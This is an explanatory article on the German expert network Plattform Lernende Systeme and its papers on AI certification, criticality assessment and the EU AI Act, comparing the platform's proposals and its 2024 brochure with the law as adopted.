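# Plattform Lernende Systeme and the EU AI Act

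## The platform and its work on certification before the AI Act, 2017 to 2020

Plattform Lernende Systeme (PLS, "learning systems platform") is a German network of about 200 artificial intelligence experts from research, business and civil society, founded by the federal research ministry in 2017. Its members write papers and give interviews on how Germany should develop, use and regulate AI. Several of these publications concern the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission proposed the law on 21 April 2021, and it has been in force since 1 August 2024. In November 2020, before there was a draft, a group of PLS members published a white paper on the law's central problem: which AI systems need an outside test, and who should carry it out.

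### Structure and status

The idea for PLS came from acatech, the German academy of engineering sciences, and from a panel on autonomous systems in the Hightech-Forum, an advisory body to the federal government. acatech houses the platform's office. The research minister and the president of acatech chair PLS together. In late 2020 the chairs were Anja Karliczek and Karl-Heinz Streibich, and they are now Dorothee Bär and Claudia Eckert. A steering committee of researchers and company representatives decides on content and strategy. The ministry appointed its members (Plattform Lernende Systeme, 2026).

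This is slightly at odds with how the platform describes itself. Its progress report, *KI verantwortlich gestalten* (2025), calls PLS an "independent broker" that promotes exchange between disciplines and dialogue with society. The press office had used the same phrase in *Zukunftsfähig mit KI* (2020), in a sentence that also gave PLS the aim of making Germany a leading supplier of learning systems. A minister co-chairs PLS and her ministry picks its steering committee, so it is not independent of government in the way that a trade association or a consumer group is. These ties do not prove that the ministry influences what the members write, and the members are unpaid.

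Working groups at Plattform Lernende Systeme (PLS) produce its papers. An early flyer lists seven groups, on subjects ranging from health care to robots in hostile environments. The certification paper, *Zertifizierung von KI-Systemen* (Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel, November 2020), has twenty authors. Thirteen are researchers, six are from companies (including Bosch, SAP and Deutsche Telekom) and one is from the German trade union confederation. Four of the authors were guests. The paper is based on interviews with PLS members and with people at the institutes and companies involved.

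Calling the result "the PLS position" is therefore a common shorthand for the view of sixteen members and four guests. acatech's *Certification of AI Systems (White Paper)*, a short English summary, credits the findings to the platform as a whole, and Heesen and colleagues do the same in places. The closest thing to a statement by PLS as a body is a position paper that the steering committee wrote in the same month. The committee asked for trustworthy, certifiable AI and warned that over-regulation could turn certification into an obstacle to innovation. It gave a general direction more than a certification scheme. The scheme comes from the white paper by Heesen and colleagues.

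### The basic terms of the AI Act

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. The European Commission's proposal, *Vorschlag für eine Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2021), set out four classes. The law bans a few practices because they violate the Union's values. High-risk systems, which pose considerable risks to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, may go on the market only if they meet certain requirements. Annex III lists areas, such as hiring and law enforcement, in which systems count in principle as high-risk. Chatbots and "deepfakes" (artificial images or recordings that pass for real ones) are in a class subject only to transparency duties, and the Commission proposed no new obligations for all other systems.

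High-risk systems must meet requirements on data quality, testing, risk management, documentation and human oversight throughout their life. A conformity assessment is a check that a system meets these requirements before it is marketed. Depending on the system, the provider does this itself or calls in a notified body, an independent testing organisation authorised by a state. To support innovation, the Commission also provided for regulatory sandboxes (in German *Reallabore*), supervised settings in which companies can develop and test AI systems before marketing them.

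### Criticality, 2019 to 2020

PLS authors usually write of "criticality" where the Commission writes of risk. They mean the potential danger from using an AI system in a specific context. Their starting point was a report that two computer scientists wrote for the federation of German consumer organisations, *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse* (Krafft and Zweig 2019). It argued that monitoring every algorithmic decision system would take disproportionate effort and hold back innovation. If an online shop wrongly concludes that a customer likes loud patterns, she notices after a few bad suggestions and can go elsewhere. The potential danger is greater with a medical test. The Canadian company Winterlight Labs had trained software for the early detection of diseases such as Alzheimer's on native English speakers with a particular dialect. The software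 then misclassified the pauses of less fluent speakers as symptoms.

Krafft and Zweig's best example is airline seating, because the harm is not visible in a single case. In a passenger survey, 35 per cent of Ryanair customers who would not pay extra for their seats sat apart from their group, against an average of 18 per cent. This may be a safety risk as well as an annoyance, since a study by the Royal Aeronautical Society found that separated families move towards each other in an evacuation, possibly against the escape routes. Krafft and Zweig concluded that one has to assess an algorithm together with the social setting in which it works.

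They place each system in a matrix with two dimensions, the harm it could do and how far people depend on its decision. The matrix is divided into five regulatory classes. Class 0 has no technical requirements. Class 1 requires constant outside monitoring that treats the system as a black box, and class 2 requires a check of the system's aims. Class 3 allows only systems whose decisions people can trace, and class 4 allows no algorithmic decision systems.

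The federal Data Ethics Commission, an expert body that advised the government, also used levels of criticality in its 2019 report. According to Heesen and colleagues, the commission saw these levels as a way to think about whether regulation is necessary and how far it should go.

In a white paper of February 2020, the European Commission took a cruder approach, dividing AI into high risk and everything else and considering binding requirements only for high-risk systems. The German federal government replied in June that it wanted more than two levels. It doubted that existing law would be enough for every system below the top level, since the Commission had itself conceded that the law left gaps. It also objected that a system would count as high-risk only if both its sector and its intended use were risky, which would leave out dangerous uses in other sectors. The Commission had already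 had to make exceptions for hiring and for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features.

The German federal government asked for a scheme that classifies applications by the severity and likelihood of the harm they could cause, with no specific controls on harmless ones. It supported a compulsory conformity assessment for high-risk systems before they are marketed, and repeated assessments for systems that keep learning. It also wanted the Commission to consider exemptions for research, including sandboxes, and for emergencies such as a pandemic. The government had asked for more than two risk levels, and the four classes in the 2021 proposal met that request only in part, because testing was compulsory for just one class.

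### Which systems need a certificate

Heesen and colleagues use "certification" only for a product assessment by an independent third party, not for one by the manufacturer or its customer. Certification can be voluntary or required by law.

In the paper, whether certification should be mandatory depends on a system's criticality, a concept based on Krafft and Zweig's two dimensions. The first dimension is potential harm to life and to other protected goods, such as privacy or the environment. It covers how likely and severe the damage is, how long it lasts and whether anyone can contain it. Links to other systems can spread the damage but can also add safeguards. The second dimension is people's room for manoeuvre, which includes whether they can avoid the system, switch off functions or choose a different product. The more autonomously a system acts, the more of these options tend to pass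 from the person to the machine.

According to the paper, the level should not be worked out by simple arithmetic. A risk to life weighs heavily even if people have many ways to intervene. Autonomy alone does little to determine the level. A robot vacuum cleaner that works while its owner is out is mostly harmless, but it becomes more critical if it collects data about the household and sends them to the manufacturer. A well-secured autonomous robot may even be safer than one that leaves more to people. The assessment therefore has to start from the particular use, and the same technology can end up at different levels.

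From low to high criticality, Heesen and colleagues arrange the possible responses roughly as follows.

| Response | Who checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No check, or a voluntary one | Nobody, the manufacturer, or a third party of its choice | Spam filters, plagiarism detection |
| Compulsory self-commitment or criteria agreed within an industry | Manufacturer, customer or accredited third party | None given |
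| Compulsory certification | Third party appointed by the state | Allocation of university places |
| Compulsory certification by the state | Public authority | Credit scoring by companies with great market power |
| Official approval under a specific law | Body acting for the state | Self-driving cars on public roads |
| Restriction or ban | The state | Possibly remote biometric identification |

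For compulsory procedures the state assesses criticality or decides who does. Where certification is voluntary, the authors leave that judgement to companies and developers.

### What the testers should look for

A certificate can cover the product, meaning the algorithm, the data, the design and the effects on people and other systems. It can also cover the process by which a company develops, introduces and maintains the system. The paper recommends certifying the product or combining the two approaches. It expresses scepticism about certifying individual developers, since the cost may be out of proportion to the result, and describes certifying whole manufacturers as often impracticable.

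Every certification should include six minimum criteria, which the annex defines:

- transparency, traceability and clear responsibility
- functional safety and reliability
- avoidance of unintended effects on people, other systems and the environment
- equality and freedom from discrimination
- protection of privacy and personality
- self-determination, including knowledge that an AI system is in use and what role humans play in the decision

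Four further criteria are optional and would earn a kind of "certification plus": open interfaces, usability and good working conditions, sustainability, and clear labelling of what a system can and cannot do. The minimum criteria are meant to prevent obvious and immediate dangers, and they allow justified exceptions. For instance, an operator protecting trade secrets might have to disclose that it uses AI but not how the system works.

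Many of the questions that go with these criteria are not yet usable as tests. "Is the system transparent?" has no firm answer until somebody decides what to measure, so the paper calls for research to make such terms workable. Calibration is more precise. If an algorithm gives members of a group a 30 per cent probability of having some characteristic, about 30 per cent of them should have it. Testers could also ask where the training data come from, whether they are valid and whether they contain discriminatory categories. But good data do not guarantee a good system, and careful preparation can make poor data usable, so the paper rejects training data as the sole basis for a certificate.

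### Who should test

The paper proposes building on existing institutions. The national accreditation body, DAkkS, would authorise the testers. TÜV, the technical inspection organisations known in Germany for car inspections, could examine functional safety. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the test centres it recognises could cover IT security, and data protection authorities could cover data protection. Judging the context of use is harder to leave to engineers, and for this the paper calls for involving several disciplines and the affected groups.

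None of these bodies was ready in 2020. There were hardly any recognised standards specific enough to test against, and expertise and testing tools were also scarce. The paper therefore recommends that research institutes help develop tools, provide test environments and train inspectors. Stefan Wrobel and the guest author Maximilian Poretschkin had a stake in this advice, because they worked at the Fraunhofer institute IAIS, which was already developing test methods with the BSI and the standards institute DIN in the project *Zertifizierte KI*. The advice may still be right, since the testing bodies needed tools they did not have.

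### Systems that keep learning

A certificate describes a product at one moment, but some AI systems keep changing in use. Heesen and colleagues therefore propose a first certification on delivery, a second when the system goes into operation, mainly in especially critical areas, and regular re-examination after that, modelled on periodic car inspections. The intervals could become longer if nothing unusual happens, or if the manufacturer can show that further learning cannot make the system less safe. A new certificate would be compulsory after a recall.

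They suggest re-examining systems with a "freeze" procedure, in which the tester keeps an old version of the system and compares the current one with it. If a manufacturer replaces one part, such as a car's pedestrian detection, recertifying that part might be enough. Repeat tests could also be less extensive than the first, and benchmarks supplied by the manufacturer might suffice.

These savings carry a risk that the paper only partly addresses. It calls for a first certification to cover the whole system as well as its components, because components that are harmless on their own can cause harm together. The same can happen after an update. The paper says testers should watch for this, but does not explain how a test of one module, or a benchmark from the manufacturer, would detect it.

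### Avoiding over-regulation

Certification was already so slow and expensive for conventional software that companies sometimes did without improvements. In an earlier discussion paper from 2020, PLS members had also worried about barriers for start-ups and about competitors switching to technology that needs no certificate.

The white paper's main remedy is for the state to leave most AI applications alone, on the expectation that they will be unproblematic. Where testing is necessary, it should be more thorough for more critical systems, and documentation may be enough for less critical ones. AI rules should close gaps in existing product and sector law without competing with it, and an expert panel would periodically check for new gaps. Companies whose components or development process had already passed a test would face lower hurdles later.

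How much regulation this would avoid depends on the thresholds between the levels, which Heesen and colleagues did not set. They thought regulators should do so after a public debate and studies of more cases. The order of the responses is clear, but a company whose product was not among the examples could not have told which level applied to it. Heesen and colleagues did not estimate the cost of certification, and they expressly made no claim about how many applications belong at each level.

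## The November 2021 white paper on the Commission's proposal

Seven months after the Commission presented its proposal for the AI Act, members of two PLS working groups published a detailed response, *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen in ihren jeweiligen Anwendungskontexten*. Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel support the basic idea of regulating AI systems by risk, but with two main reservations. They consider assessing a system before it goes into use necessary but not sufficient for trustworthy AI. They also want regulators to judge each system in its context instead of relying on a fixed list of high-risk areas.

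The three named authors led a group of fifteen. Twelve work in research and three for companies (Infineon, secunet and Deutsche Telekom). The group includes Katharina Zweig and Tobias Krafft, whose matrix of harm and dependence had shaped the 2020 certification paper, but nobody from a trade union or a consumer organisation. Eight authors also gave short interviews, which fill much of the second half of the paper. Their answers are personal views, and some conflict with the joint text.

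The paper has a narrower scope than the Commission's proposal. It covers only systems that learn from data, especially those that compute decisions, and excludes military uses and deliberate misuse. It does include unintended side effects. For example, a robot lawnmower's intended effect is a mown lawn, while its noise is an unintended effect that is also forbidden at night.

### Why an assessment in advance is not enough

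People harmed by an AI system often lack the skills and resources to deal with the consequences. Heesen and colleagues therefore see it as part of the state's duty of care to assess dangers before a system is in use.

Harm from learning systems is hard to foresee. A system may change during use, and some risks arise only when people behave in ways the developers did not expect. Any classification also simplifies a complicated situation. The white paper therefore calls for additional ex post measures, which apply during or after use, especially for systems that act with great autonomy or could do irreversible damage. It recommends that lawmakers set up these measures in advance.

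Their emphasis on context has a similar origin. In acatech's *AI regulation* (2021), the press release on the paper, Jessica Heesen gives the example of software that detects hate speech, which may seem fairly unobjectionable at first but which a totalitarian state could use to find and remove criticism. The example supports her point, but an assessor could catch this danger before the software went on sale only by knowing who was going to use it.

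### The two dimensions

Heesen and colleagues sort the criteria under the same two dimensions as the 2020 certification paper, possible harm and the individual's freedom of action. The table lists the Commission's criteria, as the authors understood them, and the criteria they added.

| | Commission's criteria | Additions |
|---|---|---|
| Harm: severity | Harm already caused, or the risk of it; extent of its effects; likelihood of harming many people; likelihood of causing several kinds of harm | Harm to individuals and to society as a whole; material and immaterial harm |
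| Harm: likelihood | Number of users | Frequency of use; persistence of the threat; controllability of the threat |
| Freedom of action | Dependence on the result; vulnerability; reversibility; legal remedies; ability of existing EU law to prevent the risk | Opt-out and configuration; real ability to decide; market structure |

The additions on severity mainly clarify what counts as harm. Harm includes loss of privacy and threats to the stability of democracy, as well as damage to property. Harm to society can exceed the sum of the individual harms because effects may reinforce each other. The white paper does not propose weights for these harms and calls for the groups concerned to seek a consensus.

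The probability of a given harm from an AI system is usually unknown, so the white paper accepts the number of users as a stand-in and adds how often those people use the system. Frequency of use is still a rough measure, because it indicates how many chances there are for something to go wrong but not how often something does. The criteria of persistence and controllability, which draw on the 2020 paper, cover how long a dangerous situation lasts and whether the user can end or limit it. Control is harder when systems are closely connected, because one system's wrong result can become another's input.

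The first addition on freedom of action is whether people can opt out of a system or configure it, for example by refusing to let a search engine personalize results with their data. It also matters whether they have to confirm the system's proposals. Software that recommends a share sale leaves the owner more freedom than software that carries out the sale. In high-frequency trading, the system acts too fast for anyone to intervene.

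The authors also ask whether users can decide in practice, since missing information, complexity or outside influence may prevent them from doing so. Finally, they consider how much choice the market offers. People have hardly any if one provider has a monopoly or the state makes a system compulsory, whereas real competition reduces the need for regulation.

Providers have little control over how vulnerable the affected people are, but they can build in an opt-out and label their systems clearly, so a company could lower the criticality of its product through better design. That seems a useful incentive, as long as somebody checks that people can really use their options.

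### A wrong order and a failing car

The paper illustrates reversibility with two failures. In the first, an AI system places a mistaken online order for a customer. The customer can return the goods, and the provider can reprogram the system. In the second, a system meant to protect lives in a car malfunctions, and somebody is injured or killed. The carmaker can improve the system to prevent further accidents, but that does not help the victim.

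The white paper does not take the comparison further, but most of the other criteria support the same conclusion. The car failure may kill someone, whereas the order costs money. A customer can switch off automatic ordering, while a driver may have only seconds to react. If cars exchange data, the error could also spread to other vehicles.

Freedom of action differs just as much. Elsewhere in the paper, a smart fridge reorders food only with its owner's explicit permission, ideally within limits on quantity or price, or asks for approval each time. A pedestrian in front of the car has no such control, may not know that the car relies on AI, and did not choose its manufacturer. An ordering service might rank higher only on frequency of use, since it could have more users.

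This is an easy case, because one system is worse in nearly every respect. It is harder to rank a dangerous system that people can refuse against a mostly harmless one that the state makes compulsory. The 2020 certification paper at least gave extra weight to a risk to life, but neither paper has a general rule for weighing one dimension against the other.

### Why there are no scores or thresholds

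Heesen and colleagues want assessors to assign a level to each risk factor, starting with the parts of a system and treating any combination of systems as a new system. They do not define these levels or the point at which a system becomes high-risk because, they say, nobody can yet reliably measure, or even describe, the harm that AI systems might do to society. As in 2020, they want more research and a public debate first.

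This reasoning depends on a contrast with older safety engineering. In a classic hazard analysis, engineers work out which faults could lead to an accident, how severe it would be and, in some versions, how likely it is. To do this, they need a known system design and reliable probabilities. Armin Grunwald, who heads the German parliament's office of technology assessment, points out in his interview that this knowledge is often missing for AI systems still in development. For the more speculative systems, experts can only describe plausible scenarios.

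Werner Damm, who directs a research centre at the University of Oldenburg, is more specific about which safety methods still work. Early in a design, a team can examine every subsystem and flow of information and ask how a failure would affect the safety of the whole. He considers this method excellent for AI-based systems too. Later, engineers can draw a fault tree, which traces a hazard back to combinations of component failures and may reveal a single component whose failure would be enough to cause the hazard. They can also do this for learning systems, but they can't calculate the probabilities, because according to Damm no reliable method exists for determining how likely a learning system is to misclassify something or make a wrong decision.

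Damm's objection is a good reason not to set numerical thresholds for failure, but it does not rule out levels. Carmakers already use ISO 26262, which sorts safety-relevant electronics into four levels, with stricter development requirements at the higher ones, whether or not the system contains AI. German rules on critical infrastructure even use plain quantities. Thomas Schauf of Deutsche Telekom cites a threshold of 22 million cubic metres of drinking water a year, although this measures the size of a waterworks, not the danger from its software.

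The Commission itself had considered a more definite scheme. A draft of the AI Act, which Tech Monitor dated to January 2021, leaked before the official proposal. A French law blog's copy of the draft, hervecausse.info's *Proposition de Reglement UE du 21 avril 2021* (2021), has an optional clause under which the Commission would have defined degrees of severity and probability and decided which combinations amount to a high risk. Article 7 of the official proposal has no such clause.

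The white paper's caution is most convincing for discrimination and harm to democracy, where there is no accident record and no agreed unit for measuring damage. The paper could probably have gone further on physical safety.

### What Article 7 is for

Heesen and colleagues describe the proposal as combining a list of areas in which systems always count as high-risk with an assessment by criteria. They would rather assess every system individually, but the proposal's criteria were never meant for testing individual products.

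Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs third-party testing under EU law, or if it is listed in Annex III. Article 7 lets the Commission add systems to Annex III if they belong to one of its eight areas and are at least as risky as those already listed. The criteria for judging that risk guide the Commission's decision. Companies do not apply them to their own products, and an unlisted system does not become high-risk just because it meets them. The white paper nevertheless presents such systems as a third kind of high-risk system, as if the Commission did not first have to add them to Annex III.

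Better criteria could still have made a difference. The European Commission explains in the recitals that the same method and criteria apply to the original list and to later additions. Under the adopted law, the Commission keeps its power to amend Annex III (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 7*).

The list also reflects context to some extent, because it covers particular uses rather than whole sectors. Software that helps judges to interpret the law counts as high-risk, while software that anonymises their judgments does not. Credit scoring counts, except where small providers use their own systems. An individual assessment could go further and distinguish between two products with the same purpose, for instance if customers can easily correct the mistakes of only one of them. But it would give companies less certainty than a list in which they can look up their products, because they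 could hardly predict the result of an assessment that has no thresholds.

Article 7 already covered some of the proposed additions, at least in part. The criterion on dependence concerns whether practical or legal reasons keep people from reasonably opting out of a result. The criterion on vulnerability mentions imbalances of power and knowledge, which overlaps with the ability to decide. Another criterion is the extent of a system's use, which could include frequency as well as the number of users. Persistence and controllability are more clearly new. So is market structure as a separate criterion, although a monopoly would also make it harder to opt out.

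The white paper seems to take its list of criteria from the leaked draft. Its ten criteria match the ten in the draft, leaving aside an optional eleventh, and include the likelihood of several kinds of harm, which is not in Article 7. It omits the first criterion in Article 7, the system's intended purpose. This is odd in a paper about context, since the draft had defined "intended purpose" to include the specific context and conditions of use. The authors did know the official version, because they welcome in a footnote that the Commission no longer divided the criteria into basic and additional ones.

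### Complaints and liability

The Commission had already proposed monitoring AI systems after they reach the market. Heesen and colleagues wanted to add consumer protection with easy-to-use, quick and effective complaint procedures, for instance for people who suffer discrimination by an AI system. They connect this with "data sovereignty", people's ability to check and control the use of their data even after they have consented to it.

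Detlef Houdeau of Infineon goes further in his interview. He thinks every AI system should have an emergency stop and an opt-out, whatever its criticality, and that users should be able to report malfunctions to the manufacturer, ideally automatically. But if every system had to offer an opt-out, having one would no longer help to distinguish critical systems from harmless ones.

When damage occurs, the central question in the white paper is who can best assess, bear and remove the risk. The paper's answer depends on who is dealing with whom.

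Between businesses, contract law should normally apply, so a supplier can transfer responsibility to the company that uses its system. There are exceptions for personnel decisions, for systems that affect people's personal or physical integrity, as in medicine, and for critical infrastructure. *Criticality of AI systems in their respective application contexts*, the English summary by Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel, goes further than the German text. It states that the business user "should in principle be responsible" for the results, whereas the German version allows the parties to agree on this.

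A company selling to consumers cannot pass on responsibility so easily. Regulators would decide case by case, based on how critical the system is and whether consumers know about it and can avoid its decisions. If a system's decisions could harm people physically or mentally, the white paper suggests considering limits on freedom of contract and leaving responsibility with the manufacturer. Users would remain responsible for gross negligence and criminal behaviour.

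The strictest rule is for public authorities, which would bear full responsibility under public law, to businesses as well as citizens, for harmful or unjustifiably discriminatory results. They would also have to be able to explain their AI-supported procedures at any time, because the state owes the population a justification for its actions.

The authors present this model as a refinement of the Commission's demand that one identifiable company or other economic operator take legal responsibility for the whole product. But the model is mainly about who is liable for damage, while the proposal is about who must ensure that a product meets the requirements. The Commission was dealing with liability in separate initiatives, including the planned revision of the EU's Product Liability Directive, which the authors mention. Much of the model would therefore have belonged in a different law, even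 if lawmakers had accepted it.

### Dabrock's dilemma

Peter Dabrock, a professor of ethics at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, co-wrote the paper but sharply criticizes it in his interview. He argues that if criticality depends on both what a system learns and its context, regulators have two options. They can write rules detailed enough to keep up with every change, which would hold back innovation, or they can rely mainly on liability and consumer protection after the event. In the second case, he doubts that criticality contributes much beyond a first rough check of whether a system is technically robust and suitable for its field.

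He thinks an advance assessment can at best be static, technical and limited to one field. If regulators used it to judge trustworthiness as a whole, and perhaps issued certificates on that basis, they would promise a safety they could not guarantee. The people whose data the system processes would suffer most.

The dilemma is most serious for systems that keep learning or that customers use in many different ways. An early assessment can remain valid for quite a while if the system has one stable purpose. The Commission's proposal partly addressed the problem by requiring a new conformity assessment if a system's purpose changed or if some other change might affect its compliance. Further learning would not trigger one if the provider had planned the changes and included them in the first assessment. Dabrock's objection still stands for changes that nobody planned or noticed. He agrees with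 his co-authors that ex post measures are necessary, but he expects much less than they do from the initial assessment.

### How testing would work

Stefan Wrobel and Maximilian Poretschkin are more confident about assessing systems in advance. In their joint interview, they recommend that providers of highly critical systems show that they have reduced the risks sufficiently, for example through an independent test and a certificate. Providers of less critical systems could use a certificate to prove that a product has the promised properties, which might give them an advantage over competitors.

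The testers would first define what they are testing and the context in which customers will use it. Next, they would decide which quality standards to check and what the context demands of the system. They would then begin the test itself, reviewing the development documents and measuring important properties with special tools. The test would therefore cover both the product and the process behind it, as the 2020 certification paper had also recommended.

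This procedure accounts for context, but it needs decisions that the white paper leaves open. Testers can measure a system's error rate on test data, but somebody still has to decide what rate is acceptable in a car or a hiring tool. Damm's problem also remains, because the error rate in a test may not hold in everyday use. Wrobel and Poretschkin are more concerned about practicality. They want tests that work commercially and take account of existing rules for sectors such as medical devices, and they warn against over-regulating non-critical systems.

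## The final law as the platform presented it, 2023 to 2026

Parliament and the Council agreed on the content of the AI Act on 9 December 2023, at the end of the trilogue. PLS does not appear to have published a statement at the time. Its main text on the outcome is *AI Act of the European Union*, a ten-page brochure from May 2024 that explains the law to general readers. The platform's office edited the brochure, with expertise from Bernhard Hüngsberg of Deutsche Telekom and the law professors Ruth Janal and Frauke Rostalski, so unlike the papers of 2020 and 2021, it is not a working group's position. Opinions appear mainly in a list of "potentials" and "challenges" and in three signed comments.

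Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI Act der Europäischen Union* is more reliable in the original German than in the English translation. For instance, the translation's example of a provider is a retailer of language models, while the original's is a company that develops a language model.

### Risk classes

The brochure presents the same four risk classes as the Commission's proposal. It calls the class with transparency duties "low risk" and the class without obligations, to which most systems belong, "minimal risk". It gives social scoring, the rating of people's social behaviour, as an example of a banned practice, and video games that use AI as an example of minimal risk.

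Some of the details are wrong or missing. The list of high-risk areas omits biometrics, the first area in Annex III, although a later page treats the evaluation of recorded biometric data as high-risk. The brochure also gives automatic film and music recommendations as an example of a low-risk system and says that users should get an overview of how it works. Article 50 of the AI Act contains no such duty. It covers systems that interact directly with people, such as chatbots, as well as artificially generated content, emotion recognition and the sorting of people by biometric features. Film recommendations are none of these, so they belong in the same category as video games. The error may come from confusion with the Digital Services Act, a separate EU law that requires online platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommendations.

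It also treats two duties concerning deepfakes as one. Under the AI Act, whoever uses a system to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial, while the system's provider must add the machine-readable label.

### Conformity assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider has to carry out the conformity assessment, register the system in an EU database if it is stand-alone, and then issue a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. If it later changes the system fundamentally, it has to repeat these steps.

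Providers either assess a system themselves or have a notified body examine their quality management and technical documentation. According to Plattform Lernende Systeme, a notified body is necessary for all biometric applications and in other cases, such as when no harmonised standards exist. Article 43 requires one less often than this account suggests.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it under Article 43 |
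|---|---|
| Biometric system whose provider fully applies harmonised standards, or specifications that the Commission issues in their place | Provider or notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric system without such standards, or whose provider applies them only in part | Notified body |
| System in any other Annex III area | Provider |
| AI in a product that already needs testing under certain EU product laws, such as a medical device | Whoever assesses the product under that law |

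The AI Act had no harmonised standards in May 2024, so the brochure was right about biometrics for the time being. But its wording wrongly implies that the maker of a hiring tool also needs a notified body as long as standards are missing.

The AI Act requires far less outside testing than Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel had proposed in 2020. Their examples of compulsory outside certification included the allocation of university places and credit scoring by companies with great market power, but under the Act the providers of both assess their own systems. The brochure attributes this self-assessment to a lack of expertise and standards in the institutions that could do the testing, which the 2020 paper had also found. Article 43 allows the Commission to extend assessment by notified bodies to the other listed areas later.

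### Sandboxes and small firms

According to the brochure, regulatory sandboxes allow tests under real conditions, with certain safeguards, and are meant especially for small firms and start-ups. These firms should also pay low fees for conformity assessment and have access to special advice centres. The maximum fine is 7 per cent of worldwide turnover or 35 million euros, whichever is lower for these firms and whichever is higher for larger companies, though under the AI Act these amounts apply only to banned practices.

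The brochure does not explain what a company gains from a sandbox. Under Article 57, the supervising authority gives the company guidance and a final report, which the company can use to speed up the conformity assessment. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith does not risk a fine under the AI Act, but it is still liable for damage to others. Small firms get priority and, as a rule, free access. Companies in a sandbox still have to meet all the requirements before they sell a high-risk system.

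### The threshold for general-purpose models

The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models separately because their developers do not build them for one particular use. Providers must document how they trained and tested a model and comply with European copyright law. Stricter rules apply to models that may pose systemic risks, and the brochure gives the threshold as a "computing capacity" of more than 10^25 FLOP.

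"Capacity" is misleading because the threshold in Article 51 is the total number of floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs, used to train the model. It does not measure a computer's speed or what the finished model can do. A 2025 PLS paper on medical devices makes the error explicit by giving the threshold as 10^25 operations per second. A computer that fast would do in one second what takes a supercomputer performing 10^18 operations per second about 116 days.

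The brochure lists this tiered approach among the law's benefits, because it gives European providers of smaller models a fair chance. It also reports the criticism that the computation threshold alone is a poor measure of a model's risks. The criticism has some merit, since developers can make a model more capable without using more computation to train it. But the threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. The brochure does not mention that a provider can try to rebut this presumption, or that the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users.

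### Benefits, critics and signed comments

Plattform Lernende Systeme itself calls the AI Act an important step towards comprehensive regulation. It writes that the law protects everyone's fundamental rights comprehensively, gives companies uniform rules and creates protected spaces for testing. It is more cautious about competitiveness, writing that trustworthy "AI made in Europe" could prove an advantage.

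The brochure attributes most of the objections to unnamed critics. Besides the one about computation, they concern biometric surveillance, compliance costs and uneven enforcement.

The objection to surveillance is that the exceptions to the ban on real-time biometric identification by the police are too broad. The brochure's own case study partly supports this. Police may use such systems to look for a missing person, find suspects in certain crimes or prevent a terrorist attack, with prior approval and within limits on time and place. In urgent cases they may use systems that have not passed a conformity assessment. The brochure does not mention that Article 5 also lets them start without approval in urgent cases, if they apply for it within 24 hours.

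Critics fear that the cost of compliance will hold back innovation, especially in small and medium-sized firms, but the brochure does not estimate this cost. Plattform Lernende Systeme's press release, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, describes another worry, that member states may check compliance in different ways, which could distort competition. The brochure adds to this worry by stating that member states are free to issue stricter rules than the European standards. This is mostly wrong, because the AI Act prevents states from restricting AI systems further unless it expressly allows them to, as it does for biometric identification by the police and for the protection of workers.

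The three signed comments are personal views. Hüngsberg wants people to put the opportunities of AI before its possible risks, within the law and European values, and to consider ethics from the planning stage. Marian Gläser of Brighter AI considers the duty to label synthetic content essential for curbing misinformation, and says his company already labels such content.

Janal calls the AI Act the world's first attempt to guarantee the safety of AI systems ex ante, but finds its definition of an AI system complicated. Systems that follow only rules written by humans should fall outside it, yet the recitals include some expert systems based on knowledge or rules. She expected the courts to settle borderline cases. The Commission has since published guidelines that exclude systems such as simple statistical forecasts and classical optimisation, but they do not bind the courts, so her point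 still holds.

### What became of the 2021 requests

Heesen and colleagues had asked regulators to judge systems in context instead of relying on a fixed list. The final law keeps the list but adds an exemption. Under Article 6(3), a system in an Annex III area is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. It must also do one of four kinds of work:

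- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents
- improving something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a text
- detecting departures from earlier decisions, such as a teacher's usual grading, without replacing human judgement
- preparing for an assessment, for example by translating documents

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, records its reasons and registers the system.

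The exemption comes closer to the white paper's idea that two products in the same area can differ in criticality. But it can only remove a listed system from the high-risk class, not add a dangerous one that is not on the list. The company that benefits from the exemption also makes the first judgement on whether it applies. The brochure does not mention the exemption, except perhaps in the remark that listed systems are high-risk "in principle".

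Article 7, which guides changes to the list, also has new criteria. The Commission must now consider how autonomously a system acts and whether a person can override it, which resembles the white paper's criterion of controllability. It must also consider what data the system processes and how much good it is likely to do, neither of which the white paper had proposed adding. Market structure is still not a separate criterion, and there are still no scores or thresholds. The Commission can now take systems off the list as well as add them. There is no evidence that the white paper led to any of these changes.

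People can now complain to a market surveillance authority about an AI system, and those affected by certain high-risk decisions can demand an explanation. The paper had called for quick and easy complaint procedures. Whether they turn out that way will depend on how the authorities handle the cases.

Liability remained outside the AI Act. The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024, which member states must apply to products marketed after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product. It also makes it easier for injured people to prove their case, as a Bundestag overview of EU rules on AI sets out. Manufacturers cannot exclude this liability by contract, which resembles the white paper's suggestion to limit freedom of contract where a system could harm people physically or mentally. But the directive does not cover discrimination as such or purely financial losses.

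A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. The brochure still lists it as part of the EU's digital strategy, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Neither text has an equivalent of the white paper's strict rule for public authorities.

### Medical devices

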